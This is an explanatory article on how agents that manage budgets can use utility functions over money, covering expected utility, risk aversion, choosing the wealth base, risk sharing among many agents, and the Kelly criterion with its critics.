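# Utility functions for agents that manage a budget under risk

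## What a utility function over money tells an agent to do

A utility function over money assigns a number to each amount of wealth a person or organisation might end up with. An agent that spends or invests on behalf of that person or organisation (the principal), such as a fund manager or a program with a purchasing budget, can use those numbers to choose between options with uncertain results. The choice might be between a reliable supplier and a cheaper one that may never deliver, or between holding cash and buying a share that may double or halve in value.

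Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further coin matters less to someone who already has many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports his example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, which a rich man can sensibly buy for 9,000 ducats but a pauper cannot. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the method from a short list of axioms, and in the 1960s Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt worked out how to measure the caution a given utility function produces.

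With a utility function over money, an agent can accept a small bet and refuse a scaled-up version of it, whereas an agent that ranks options by the money they bring in on average would accept both. Wahde (2007), in *Utility and rational decision-making*, uses such a pair of bets to show why few people rank options by average money. In the first, a coin toss wins $3 or loses $2, for an average gain of 50 cents, and most people would probably take it. The second multiplies both sums by 100,000, which raises the average gain to $50,000, yet most people would refuse it because they could not absorb a loss of $200,000.

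### Expected utility and the numbers that matter

Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an option leaves wealth W₁ with probability p₁, W₂ with probability p₂ and so on, then

EU = p₁·u(W₁) + p₂·u(W₂) + …

The agent works this out for every option open to it and takes the one with the highest figure.

The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Replacing u with a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, changes every option's expected utility from EU to a·EU + b, because the probabilities sum to 1. The same option therefore still has the highest expected utility. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, by a choice of zero point and unit. A designer can freely set the utility of two wealth levels, say 0 for $1,000 and 1 for $1 million, and the agent's choices between gambles then determine the rest.

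Other changes to the utilities can change the agent's decision, even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry without the umbrella has utility 10, staying dry with it 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it. The decision changes because it depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities.

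### The axioms

Why average utilities at all, rather than, say, judge each option by its worst outcome? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered by starting from preferences between gambles and asking what would make them orderly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states their conditions as four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
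- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent mixes each of them with the same chance of some third outcome.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, it ranks gambles by the expected value of some function u, which is unique except for the rescaling described above. Conversely, any agent that ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

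Transitivity is the easiest axiom to defend for an agent with a bank account. Suppose the agent will swap A for B, B for C, and then pay a small fee to swap C for A. It ends up with A again, minus the fee, and a counterparty who notices can repeat the cycle. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10. Many people say that no such risk is justified, but they take one when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

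Independence is the axiom that people actually break. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of winning nothing is set to 0, the first implies that 0.34·u(2,400) is greater than 0.33·u(2,500), and the second implies the reverse. Philosophers still disagree about whether such people are making a mistake, but either way, a principal with these preferences will have to revise one of them or accept an agent that overrides it.

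### Why a bending curve means caution

The logarithmic function u(W) = ln W is the usual first choice of utility function for money. On a graph with final wealth on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis, its curve climbs steeply at the left and flattens towards the right. A straight line joins the points on the curve above $5,000 and $20,000. The expected utility of any gamble between those two amounts is the height of this line above the gamble's mean. With equal chances, the mean is $12,500, which is directly below the line's midpoint.

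The curve passes above that midpoint, so $12,500 for certain has a higher utility than a gamble that averages $12,500. In this theory, risk aversion means only that the agent prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. An agent has this preference for gambles between any two amounts if its utility curve is concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. If u is a straight line, the line between the two points lies on top of it, so the agent is risk-neutral and ranks gambles by expected money alone.

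The gap also has a size in dollars. The utilities of the two outcomes are ln 5,000 = 8.517 and ln 20,000 = 9.903, and their average is 9.210. Move left from the midpoint until you meet the curve, and you arrive at $10,000, because ln 10,000 is also 9.210. This is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble:

u(CE) = EU

The risk premium is the expected value of the gamble minus its certainty equivalent, here $12,500 − $10,000 = $2,500. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes it as the most that an agent would give up to avoid the risk. An agent with utility ln W that holds this gamble should sell it for any sure sum above $10,000. Similarly, an agent whose total wealth is $10,000 is indifferent between keeping it and taking a coin toss that would either double or halve it, even though the toss gains $2,500 on average.

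Both quantities are in dollars and neither changes when the designer rescales u, so they are much better to show a principal than the utilities themselves.

### Measuring how cautious a curve is

The second derivative u''(W) describes how quickly the slope of the curve changes. It is negative for a risk-averse agent, but its size means nothing: multiply u by 10 and u'' grows tenfold, while every choice stays the same. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, used a measure that avoids the difficulty by dividing by the slope. Economists call it absolute risk aversion, or the Arrow–Pratt measure:

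A(W) = −u''(W) / u'(W)

The formula comes straight out of the risk premium, by steps that *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024) sets out. Take a small gamble z with mean zero and variance σ², and call its risk premium π. By definition u(W − π) equals the expected value of u(W + z). The left side is approximately u(W) − π·u'(W). The right side is approximately u(W) + ½σ²·u''(W), since the term in z averages to zero. Equate them and

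π ≈ ½σ²·A(W)

For ln W the slope is 1/W and the second derivative is −1/W², so absolute risk aversion is 1/W. An agent with $10,000 that faces an even chance of gaining or losing $1,000 has a risk premium of about ½ × 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = $50. The exact figure is $50.13. If the agent has $100,000, the premium for the same gamble falls to about $5.

Often the natural unit is a share of wealth rather than a number of dollars, and Pratt's paper treats risks in that form as well. Relative risk aversion is wealth times absolute risk aversion:

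R(W) = W·A(W) = −W·u''(W) / u'(W)

An agent with utility ln W, where W is its wealth, has a relative risk aversion of 1 at every level of wealth. It would therefore pay up to about 0.5% of its wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10%. This risk premium is about $50 for an agent with $10,000 and $500 for one with $100,000.

The approximation is only good for small gambles. Applied to the $5,000 or $20,000 case, with A(W) taken at the mean, it gives a risk premium of $2,250 instead of $2,500. Absolute risk aversion is still informative about large gambles, though. Pratt showed that if one utility function has at least as much absolute risk aversion as another at every level of wealth, it also has at least as large a risk premium for gambles of any size. Absolute risk aversion also determines u, apart from rescaling, so choosing a utility function amounts to choosing how A varies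 with wealth. If A is constant (the CARA family), the agent accepts the same gambles whether rich or poor. If A falls as wealth rises, the premium for a given gamble falls too. *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) takes this last result from Pratt as its starting point.

That fall can reverse a decision. In an exercise from *Expected utility theory problems*, a bet offers a 60% chance of winning $150 and a 40% chance of losing $100, and the person deciding has utility ln W. With $300, she accepts because the bet has an expected utility of 5.785, against 5.704 for declining. After her wealth drops to $150, she refuses the same bet, at 4.987 against 5.011, even though her utility function has not changed. An agent that follows ln W therefore needs a current, correct figure for W to decide whether to take a bet.

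### Utility is neither pleasure nor effort

Contemporary decision theorists mostly use utility to record preferences, including preferences between gambles. The word is easy to misread because Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used it for pleasure or happiness. *Expected utility* (2002) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the numerical scale had any normative significance.

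Under ln W, the step from $5,000 to $10,000 adds 0.693 to utility, and so does the step from $10,000 to $20,000. This means that an agent with $10,000 would be indifferent between keeping it and taking an even gamble between $5,000 and $20,000, not that the two steps bring the principal equal satisfaction. Comparing the utilities of two principals also requires further assumptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people can rank every option and every lottery alike while one finds the best outcome wonderful and the other finds it only the least bad.

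Multiplying an agent's utility function by 1,000 does not make it search harder for a bargain, because the multiplication changes none of its choices. Effort matters only through its consequences. If another hour of searching costs $50 in fees, the designer subtracts $50 from the agent's wealth, W, in every outcome that follows. The scale matters if the designer adds a separate term to the utility of wealth, such as a penalty for delay, because multiplying only one term changes their relative weight.

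### Why the designer has to choose the curve

The four axioms do not require a utility function to have any particular shape. A straight line satisfies them, so an agent instructed only to maximise expected money already has a utility function, though it is a dangerous one.

Suppose such an agent has $10,000 and can stake any part of it on a bet that pays even money and wins 60% of the time. If it stakes s dollars, its expected wealth is 10,000 + 0.6s − 0.4s, or 10,000 + 0.2s. This rises with s, so the agent stakes all $10,000. If it wins and is offered the bet again, it stakes everything again for the same reason. Over ten rounds, its expected wealth is about $61,900, far more than cautious betting would have earned. But it has only a 0.6% chance of holding $10.24 million and a 99.4% chance of ruin, the loss of all the money it can use, after which it cannot act. This happens even though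 the agent calculates correctly. Any favourable bet, however slim the edge, makes ruin almost certain if repeated enough times, so long as the agent can choose its stake freely and the odds do not worsen as the stake grows.

Few principals would want this, but few would think to forbid it, because a human manager would hold back without being told to. LaValle (2020), in *Constructing a utility function*, observes that in the vast majority of applications people create utility functions without regard to what the axioms imply, and that the proof that a utility function exists doesn't give a systematic way to build one. In most cases the designer has to propose a curve, check it against the principal's preferences and try again.

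Certainty equivalents give a concrete way to do that checking. In an example from Wahde, a person is indifferent between a sure $30 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, then u(30) = 0.5. Asking which sure amount the person values the same as an even chance of $30 or nothing gives the amount with utility 0.25, and a handful of such answers is enough to sketch the curve. The gamble between $5,000 and $20,000 can be the first question. A principal who prefers a sure $9,000 to the gamble is more cautious than ln W implies, while one who would give up the gamble only for $12,000 or more is close to risk-neutral.

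## Deciding whose money is at risk and what counts as wealth

The designer of an agent with utility ln W has to specify whose wealth W is. If a purchasing agent manages a $10,000 budget for a firm that has $1 million including that budget, the wealth base (the total to which the agent applies its utility function) could be either figure.

Suppose a trader offers the agent a deal with equal chances of gaining $9,000 or losing $6,000, an expected gain of $1,500. If the wealth base is the agent's $10,000 budget, it would end up with $19,000 or $4,000. Under log utility, the certainty equivalent of two equally likely outcomes is the square root of their product, here √(19,000 × 4,000) ≈ $8,718. That is $1,282 less than the agent has now, so it refuses. If the wealth base is the whole firm's $1,000,000, the outcomes are $1,009,000 and $994,000, and their certainty equivalent is $1,001,472. The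 deal is now worth $1,472, so the agent accepts. The utility function is the same in both cases, but the risk premium drops from $2,782 to $28.

The firm's total gives the better answer because the firm keeps the gain and bears the loss, whichever agent signs the deal. Using it also makes the decision less sensitive to errors in W. A principal with log utility should accept this deal at any wealth above $18,000, so a tenfold error in estimating the firm's wealth would not change the decision.

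A small budget can still matter. If the firm won't refill it, an agent that has lost $6,000 may have to pass up good purchases later. The designer can count this cost in dollars and include it in the deal's payoff, which is how Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, treats the costs of financial distress. If the lost purchases would have earned the firm $2,000, the losing outcome is a loss of $8,000, and the deal is still worth about $464 to the firm. Shrinking W to $10,000 instead would make the agent cautious about every deal, including those that put no later purchase at risk. A principal that only wants to stop one agent from losing too much can set a hard limit on spending.

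### A hundred cautious agents

Now suppose the firm divides its whole $1 million equally among 100 such agents, each offered its own version of the deal, with independent results. If every agent applies ln W to its own $10,000, they all refuse and the firm earns nothing.

If all 100 agents accept, the expected gain is $150,000. One deal has a standard deviation of $7,500, and because the variances of independent bets add, the total has a standard deviation of √100 × $7,500 = $75,000. The firm loses money only if fewer than 40 agents win, which has a probability of about 1.8%. With log utility over its own wealth, the firm values the 100 deals together at about $147,500. The firm forgoes this value even though every agent has followed its rule correctly.

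*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three papers for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, makes a similar point with a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would decline it once but take it 100 times. The average gain is $125 a toss, not the $250 given in the papers. Clatterbuck and her colleagues expect automation to multiply such choices, so being cautious about each one would forgo more money.

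It matters a great deal whether the deals are independent. If all 100 depend on the same event, such as a change in the price of one metal, the firm faces equal chances of gaining $900,000 or losing $600,000. Its certainty equivalent is then a loss of about $128,200, a hundred times the single agent's $1,282, and the firm should refuse the package. The cautious agents would have been right to refuse all 100 deals, but they would have done so without accounting for the shared risk. An agent that compares only its own deal with the firm's $1 million still values it at $1,472 and accepts, as do the other 99.

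Using the firm's wealth isn't enough when the bets are correlated. The firm would do best to take about 28 of the 100 deals, which together are worth about $20,600 to it, but no agent can work this out from its own deal. If each agent evaluates its deal as an addition to those the others have already accepted, the first 28 agents accept and the 29th refuses. This requires a shared record of open positions.

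Most cases fall in between. If one event decides all 100 deals with probability q, and the deals are otherwise independent, accepting all of them is better than accepting none as long as q is below about one half. Estimating q is the hard part. A hundred copies of one program might also overrate the same kind of deal, so their errors would be correlated even if the deals were not. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as an example of what fast, numerous and correlated systems can cause.

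### What the theory of risk sharing adds

"The Theory of Syndicates" (Robert Wilson, 1968) is about groups that choose a gamble together and divide the result. The theory is easiest to follow in terms of risk tolerance, the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion. Risk tolerance is measured in dollars, and for the utility function ln W it equals wealth, W.

Smith shows that, for small gambles, group members who trade shares freely end up holding them in proportion to their risk tolerances. They then all agree that the group's risk tolerance should be the sum of theirs. In his example, three shareholders have tolerances of $2 million, $3.33 million and $3 million. They hold 24%, 40% and 36% of a small gamble, and all want the firm to act with a tolerance of $8.33 million.

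The same reasoning explains why separate budgets make the hundred agents too cautious. Each agent evaluates a deal as if it had to bear the whole result alone, although the firm pools all the results. Each has a risk tolerance of $10,000, and these add up to $1 million, the firm's own tolerance under ln W. If the agents split one deal a hundred ways, each stands to gain $90 or lose $60 and values its share at $14.72. The hundred shares add up to $1,472, which matches the firm's own valuation of the whole deal.

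The theory is harder when agents disagree about the odds. For that case, Wilson linked the existence of a coherent group preference to linear sharing rules, under which each member's payout is a straight-line function of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected his main result by showing that linear rules are sufficient but not necessary. A designer can avoid the problem by having all the agents use the same probabilities, but any error in them will then affect every agent.

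The firm's money in turn belongs to its owners, so W may need to include their wealth too. Smith argues that a firm's managers should make decisions on behalf of the shareholders. A shareholder who has a personal risk tolerance of T and receives a fraction s of every gain and loss would want the firm to act with a tolerance of T/s. For example, someone with a tolerance of $100,000 and $10,000 of stock in a $10 billion company owns a millionth of it, so they would want the company to act with a tolerance of $100 billion.

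Smith concludes that a firm should have a risk tolerance at least as large as its own value if its shareholders are reasonably diversified, with no more than 5% of their wealth in the firm. Log utility over the firm's value gives exactly this minimum risk tolerance, so it is a cautious choice for such a firm.

Common practice is far more cautious still. Smith cites a rule of thumb of a quarter of an oil exploration unit's annual budget, and interviews in which executives' answers implied about a sixth of the firm's book equity. A sixth of the firm's value is about right for a manager with a typical attitude to risk and all his wealth in the firm, but Smith argues that managers should set such personal stakes aside. He thinks most of them mean to serve the shareholders but are misled by looking at each gamble in isolation. Either way, a designer who sets W by asking the manager who will supervise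 the agent may get an answer too cautious for the owners.

A firm with only a few owners can ask each of them how they value a gamble. In Smith's example, three equal owners value an even chance of $5 million or nothing at $1.99 million, $2.20 million and $2.18 million. A firm that acts in their interests must value it between the lowest and highest of these figures. If a family or partnership also cares about who receives what, a single W doesn't capture that concern. *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making* (Eliashberg and Winkler, 1981) instead applies utility to the whole list of individual payoffs.

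Delegating to a human adds another source of caution. Pay that depends on results gives a manager a reason to work hard, but it also gives a risk-averse manager a reason to avoid gambles that the owners would like. Economists accept some of this caution because the same pay encourages effort. A program works without performance pay, so its designer has no reason to reproduce that caution, leaving aside proposals about an AI's attitude to resources of its own.

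### Valuing what the agent buys

So far the agent has exchanged money for a chance of more money, but most agents with a budget buy goods and services, such as a spare part, a translation or an hour of computing. If W is only cash, every purchase lowers utility and the best policy is to buy nothing, so the utility function must include the value of what the agent buys.

One way is to put that value inside the logarithm. If a purchase costs c and its result is worth v dollars to the principal, utility after buying is

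u = ln(W − c + v)

The other way is to add the value outside, as a fixed number b of utility units:

u = ln(W − c) + b

If the value is inside the utility function, the agent makes any certain purchase for which v is greater than c, however much money it has left. When the value is outside, the utility it loses by paying c depends on its remaining budget. The table uses the budget as W and sets b to 0.05.

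| Budget left | Utility cost of spending $100 | Most the agent would pay for the result |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.010 | $488 |
| $2,000 | 0.051 | $98 |
| $200 | 0.693 | $10 |

The agent is willing to pay about 4.9% of its remaining budget, so it offers less for the same result as the budget shrinks. Once the budget falls below about $2,050, the agent stops buying at a price of $100 and leaves the rest unspent.

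The additive form can be right for a person spending their own money. Someone who has only $200 has good reason to turn down a $100 concert ticket that they would buy if they had $10,000. But the firm does not become poor when one of its agents spends most of a budget, and a spare part is worth as much to it at the end of the month as at the beginning.

The designer may have to keep the additive form for results that are hard to price in dollars. The firm's wealth should then go inside the logarithm. Spending $100 lowers utility by about 0.00010 whether the agent has $10,000 or $200 left, so the agent stops hoarding. The designer has to set b on this much smaller scale, because a b of 0.05 would now justify spending about $49,000 on one result.

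Putting v inside the logarithm doesn't fully solve the problem if W is still the budget. Suppose the agent has $200 left and can pay $100 for a job that has a 60% chance of producing a result worth $200 and otherwise produces nothing. The expected gain is $20. If W is the budget, the certainty equivalent of buying is about $193, which is less than the $200 the agent already has, so it refuses. If W is the firm's wealth, the job is worth almost the full $20, so the agent buys.

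This all depends on v being the value to the principal. An agent that records purchases at the price it paid would never have a reason to buy anything, and one that sets v itself can justify any purchase. The principal has to supply the values, or at least a method for estimating them.

### Leftover money and deadlines

Unspent money also needs a value. Let W₀ be everything the principal owns apart from this budget, m the money left at the end, and k what a leftover dollar is worth to the principal. Then

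u = ln(W₀ + k·m + v)

where v is now the total value of what the agent has bought. If leftover money goes back to the firm, k is 1. If it lapses, as prepaid credits do when they expire, k is 0.

Spending credits on the last day before they expire costs the principal nothing. An agent with $200 of credits should pay $100 for a result worth only $30, unless it can get something better with the same credits. Under the additive form with the budget as W, the agent counts this purchase as a loss of 0.693 units, so it refuses any result with a smaller b and lets the credits expire. Refusing a $30 result at this price would be correct if the firm could get the money back.

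Before the last day, spending money means giving up whatever else it could still buy. Suppose an agent has $100 of credits that expire tomorrow night. It can spend them today on a result worth $150, or wait for a 50% chance of an offer worth $400 tomorrow. For a firm with $1 million, these sums are small enough to compare by expected value. Waiting is worth 0.5 × $400 = $200, so the agent should wait. If the chance of tomorrow's offer were 30%, waiting would be worth $120, and the agent should buy today. With more days to go, the agent works backwards from the deadline, comparing each day's offer with the value of keeping the money one more day.

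Setting k too high or too low wastes money. If k is 1 for money that lapses, the agent leaves credits unused. If k is 0 for money that the firm could recover, the agent spends whatever remains in the last week of the budget on anything with a value above zero.

### Matching the agent to its user

When the principal is one person, the wealth base is that person's total wealth, but the designer still has to find out how cautious the person is. Leaving this unspecified doesn't make the agent neutral. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that some language models have their own stable attitudes to risk.

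Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents from off-the-shelf tools. A proxy agent acts on its user's behalf and copies the user's attitude to risk. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool sets or constrains the tool's attitude to risk, and users pick from a menu, as savers do with conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios.

The better design depends partly on whether people value caution for itself or only for what it gets them. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins, leaving the client slightly richer. A client who cares only about the money has lost nothing, but one who objects to the risk itself has been wronged even though the bet paid off, and so needs a proxy.

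They favour the tool, largely because attitudes to risk are hard to measure. In experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people were more risk-averse when playing for real money than when making hypothetical choices, and raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. Even which of two people appears more cautious can depend on the method of questioning. A model fitted closely to answers about imaginary lotteries may therefore capture little more than the method used to get them.

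This applies to certainty-equivalent questions too, so a designer shouldn't treat the answers as accurate to three digits. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) cites evidence that people differ greatly in how well they can state their preferences to an AI agent, and that these differences affect their economic outcomes. The method in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) surveys the user or company to set a target utility function and then adjusts a language model to fit it, so the method depends on the quality of the survey.

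Asking people how willing they are to take risks in general seems to work better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, the economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues found that answers to this question predicted people's behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose asking users for a number from 0 to 10, sorting them into five classes, and refining the setting separately in each domain, because someone who arrives at the airport with little time to spare may be careful with a pension. They say the scheme needs more research. They illustrate the classes by how early to arrive for an international flight, from six hours down to one, so a designer would still have to assign a utility curve to each class.

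Users' caution can also work against them. Someone who chooses the safe option for every investment will probably retire with much less money, which a cautious person wants to avoid. Applying the utility curve to the user's total wealth, instead of to each investment separately, removes some of this conflict.

Clatterbuck and colleagues would rather keep the attitude to risk out of the utility function and represent it by a separate term. They object that a single curve has trouble with choices like Allais's and doesn't show whether someone refuses an option because they dislike the outcome or because they dislike the risk. The second objection matters less when every outcome is a sum of money.

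For reckless users, they argue that the developer should set limits. A self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, and a financial assistant that puts all of its client's savings into lottery tickets may be a product that nobody should offer. Their reasons include harm to other people, the developer's duty of care and its legal exposure. They admit that they cannot say in general where recklessness begins, and that overriding a user's wishes about their own money is paternalistic. The case for limits is therefore strongest when others share the losses. (OpenAI, which sells such agents, funded the work.)

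If the user's attitude to risk is unknown, the philosopher Lara Buchak would have the agent assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this ignores the gains that a bolder user would miss. Treating a missed gain as less serious than an equal loss already assumes considerable risk aversion. Their objection is strong when the agent manages a small part of someone's wealth, because heavy caution then gives up expected gains and protects against very little. It is much weaker when the agent controls most of that wealth.

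## Logarithmic utility and the arguments for it

After deciding what W measures, a designer still has to choose the shape of the utility function. Two separate arguments support the logarithm, but for different principals and tasks. Bernoulli's, from 1738, is based on what a dollar is worth to people of different wealth. The other, from the 1950s, is based on how wealth grows when someone reinvests it over many bets.

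### Bernoulli's assumption

Bernoulli assumed that the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the wealth of the person who receives it. A dollar is then worth ten times as much to someone with $1,000 as to someone with $10,000. With k as a positive constant, the slope of the utility function is

u'(W) = k / W

and integrating gives

u(W) = k·ln W + c

Rescaling a utility function doesn't affect any choice, so the designer can set k to 1 and c to 0, which leaves ln W.

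Logarithmic utility gives Bernoulli's lottery ticket, with its even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, a definite price for each buyer. A buyer with wealth W who pays 9,000 ducats ends up with either W + 11,000 or W − 9,000. The certainty equivalent is the square root of the product of these two amounts, and it exceeds W only if W is above 49,500 ducats. A pauper with 100 ducats who finds the ticket should sell it for anything above about 1,318 ducats.

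Diminishing value alone doesn't single out the logarithm, because many other curves also make each further dollar worth less than the one before. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed the square root of wealth, which has a relative risk aversion of ½. Bernoulli accepted that curve too, as the physicist Ole Peters points out in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011). A designer who relies on Bernoulli's argument therefore has to check that the principal is indifferent to a coin toss that doubles or halves their wealth.

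### The Kelly stake

Suppose an agent can stake any share f of its wealth on a bet that it wins with probability p. If it wins, it makes a profit of b dollars for each dollar staked (b is the net odds). If it loses, the stake is gone. Its wealth becomes W(1 + bf) or W(1 − f), so its expected utility under ln W is

ln W + p·ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f)

The first term is the same whatever the agent stakes, so the best share doesn't depend on how rich it is. The other two terms make up the expected log growth per bet. To find the share that maximises them, set the derivative to zero:

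pb / (1 + bf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in f gives

f = p − (1 − p)/b

This is the Kelly stake. If the formula gives a negative number, the agent shouldn't bet.

The Kelly stake is (pb − (1 − p))/b when written over a common denominator. The numerator is the expected profit on a dollar staked, which gamblers call the edge, so the rule is to stake the edge divided by the odds. Ben Lynn, in *The Kelly Criterion*, compares two bets that both have an edge of 20 cents on the dollar. The first is an even-money bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and its Kelly stake is 20% of wealth. The second pays 5 to 1 on a die that shows a six 20% of the time. Its Kelly stake is only 4% because the bettor loses four times out of five.

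The same method works when a bet has more than two outcomes, and the stakes can look extremely large or small. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes an investment with an 80% chance of doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of wealth, although the investor who found the opportunity put in 10%. The Kelly stake was only $65 for every $10 million of wealth in a lottery whose tickets returned, on average, 82.7% more than they cost, almost all of it from the tiny chance of a top prize.

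The table below shows what happens on either side of the best stake for the 60% coin. Each agent starts with $10,000 and stakes the same share of its current wealth in 100 successive flips.

| Share staked | Expected log growth per bet | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | $45,000 | $72,400 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | $74,900 | $505,000 |
| 30% | 0.0147 | $43,700 | $3.4 million |
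| 40% | −0.0024 | $7,800 | $22 million |
| 100% | −∞ | $0 | $828 billion |

Log growth of 0.0201 is about 2.03% per bet, and no other stake gives higher growth. Growth falls to zero at a stake of about 38.9%, so an agent that stakes 40% will usually lose money over time, even though the bet is strongly in its favour. Its average wealth is still 44 times that of the Kelly bettor, because a few very lucky runs pull the average up.

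People don't find the right stake by instinct. Lynn reports an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people with training in finance or quantitative subjects $25 each to bet on this coin. The players had half an hour, enough for about 300 tosses, and the experimenters capped winnings at $250. About 95% of players would have reached the cap with Kelly stakes, but only 21% did, and 28% lost everything.

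### What Kelly and Breiman proved

John Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs, wanted to measure the value of a noisy communication channel. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before anyone else, though with some errors. The gambler could maximise his expected wealth by staking everything on each bet, but if he kept doing so, he would go broke with probability 1.

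If the gambler instead stakes a fixed share f of his wealth, each win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, so by the law of large numbers his average log growth per bet converges, with probability 1, to the expected log growth of a single bet. Kelly showed that the highest achievable growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information in Claude Shannon's sense. If 60% of the results arrive correctly, this rate is 0.029 bits per game, which is the table's 0.0201 converted from natural logarithms to base 2.

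He also showed that a gambler who uses the best share will, with probability 1, "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of one who uses any other. His proof covered only rivals who divide their money the same way every time. He left open whether a gambler could do better by varying the division during the game.

In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Leo Breiman compared a bettor who maximises expected log wealth, known as the Kelly bettor, with rivals who could vary their stakes in any way. He showed that if a rival's shortfalls from the best possible expected log growth add up without limit, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's goes to infinity with probability 1.

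Breiman's other main result is that, as the target grows, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than Kelly's. For a given target, another strategy may be quicker on average, but the number of bets it saves stays below a fixed limit, however large the target. With the 60% coin, turning $10,000 into $1 million takes about 230 bets on average at the Kelly stake and about 310 at a stake of either 10% or 30%.

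Breiman couldn't find the quickest strategy for reaching a particular finite target. He guessed that it was to bet Kelly stakes up to some threshold and then just enough to reach the target in one win. Hayes (2011) disproved this with a counterexample in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*, so the quickest strategy is more complicated, even for a simple coin game.

These results assume that the bettor faces the same favourable game repeatedly, with independent outcomes, and knows the probabilities. They also assume that the bettor leaves all profits in the bankroll, can choose the stake freely, and can divide money as finely as needed. The mathematician and card counter Edward Thorp says that the theory also extends to opportunities that change over time and to some dependence between them. In *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (1971), he warns that a real investor makes only finitely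 many bets and needs to know how quickly the advantage shows up.

With the 60% coin, the Kelly bettor's advantage shows up slowly. If one agent stakes the Kelly fraction of 20% and another stakes 10% on the same tosses, the Kelly bettor is ahead with a probability of about 63% after 10 bets, 70% after 100 and 94% after 1,000. A Kelly bettor that makes a few dozen investments a year could trail a more cautious agent for years without having made a mistake.

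### From growth to a rule for choosing

All sides accept these theorems. The economist Paul Samuelson, the rule's best-known critic, agreed in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big though years* (1979) that the Kelly bettor would beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars". They disagree about whether that is a reason for everyone to bet that way.

Kelly used the logarithm because it is additive over repeated bets. The reason, he wrote, "has nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attaches to money. But he conceded that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued being broke compared with having a fortune.

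Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, attacked the inference from "almost certainly ends up richer" to "has the highest expected utility". The inference fails even when the number of bets is enormous. Take an agent with utility −1/W, which has a relative risk aversion of 2. For the 60% coin, its expected utility after n bets is

−(1/W)·(0.6/(1 + f) + 0.4/(1 − f))ⁿ

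The best f minimizes the bracket and is the same for any n. It is about 10.1%, roughly half the Kelly stake of 20%. At the Kelly stake, the bracket equals exactly 1, so this agent would value any number of Kelly-sized bets at exactly its starting $10,000. At its own 10.1% stake, it would value 100 bets at about $27,600 and 1,000 bets at about $257 million.

The Kelly bettor still finishes ahead of the 10.1% bettor 94% of the time after 1,000 bets. For an agent with utility −1/W, the small chance of a long losing run outweighs this, because falling from $10,000 to $1,000 reduces utility by nine times as much as any amount of growth could increase it.

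Under less risk-averse utility functions, the best share of the budget to stake also stays the same however many bets follow. It is about 38.5% under Cramer's square root, which leaves almost no long-run growth, and 100% under linear utility, so repetition doesn't make a risk-neutral agent any more cautious.

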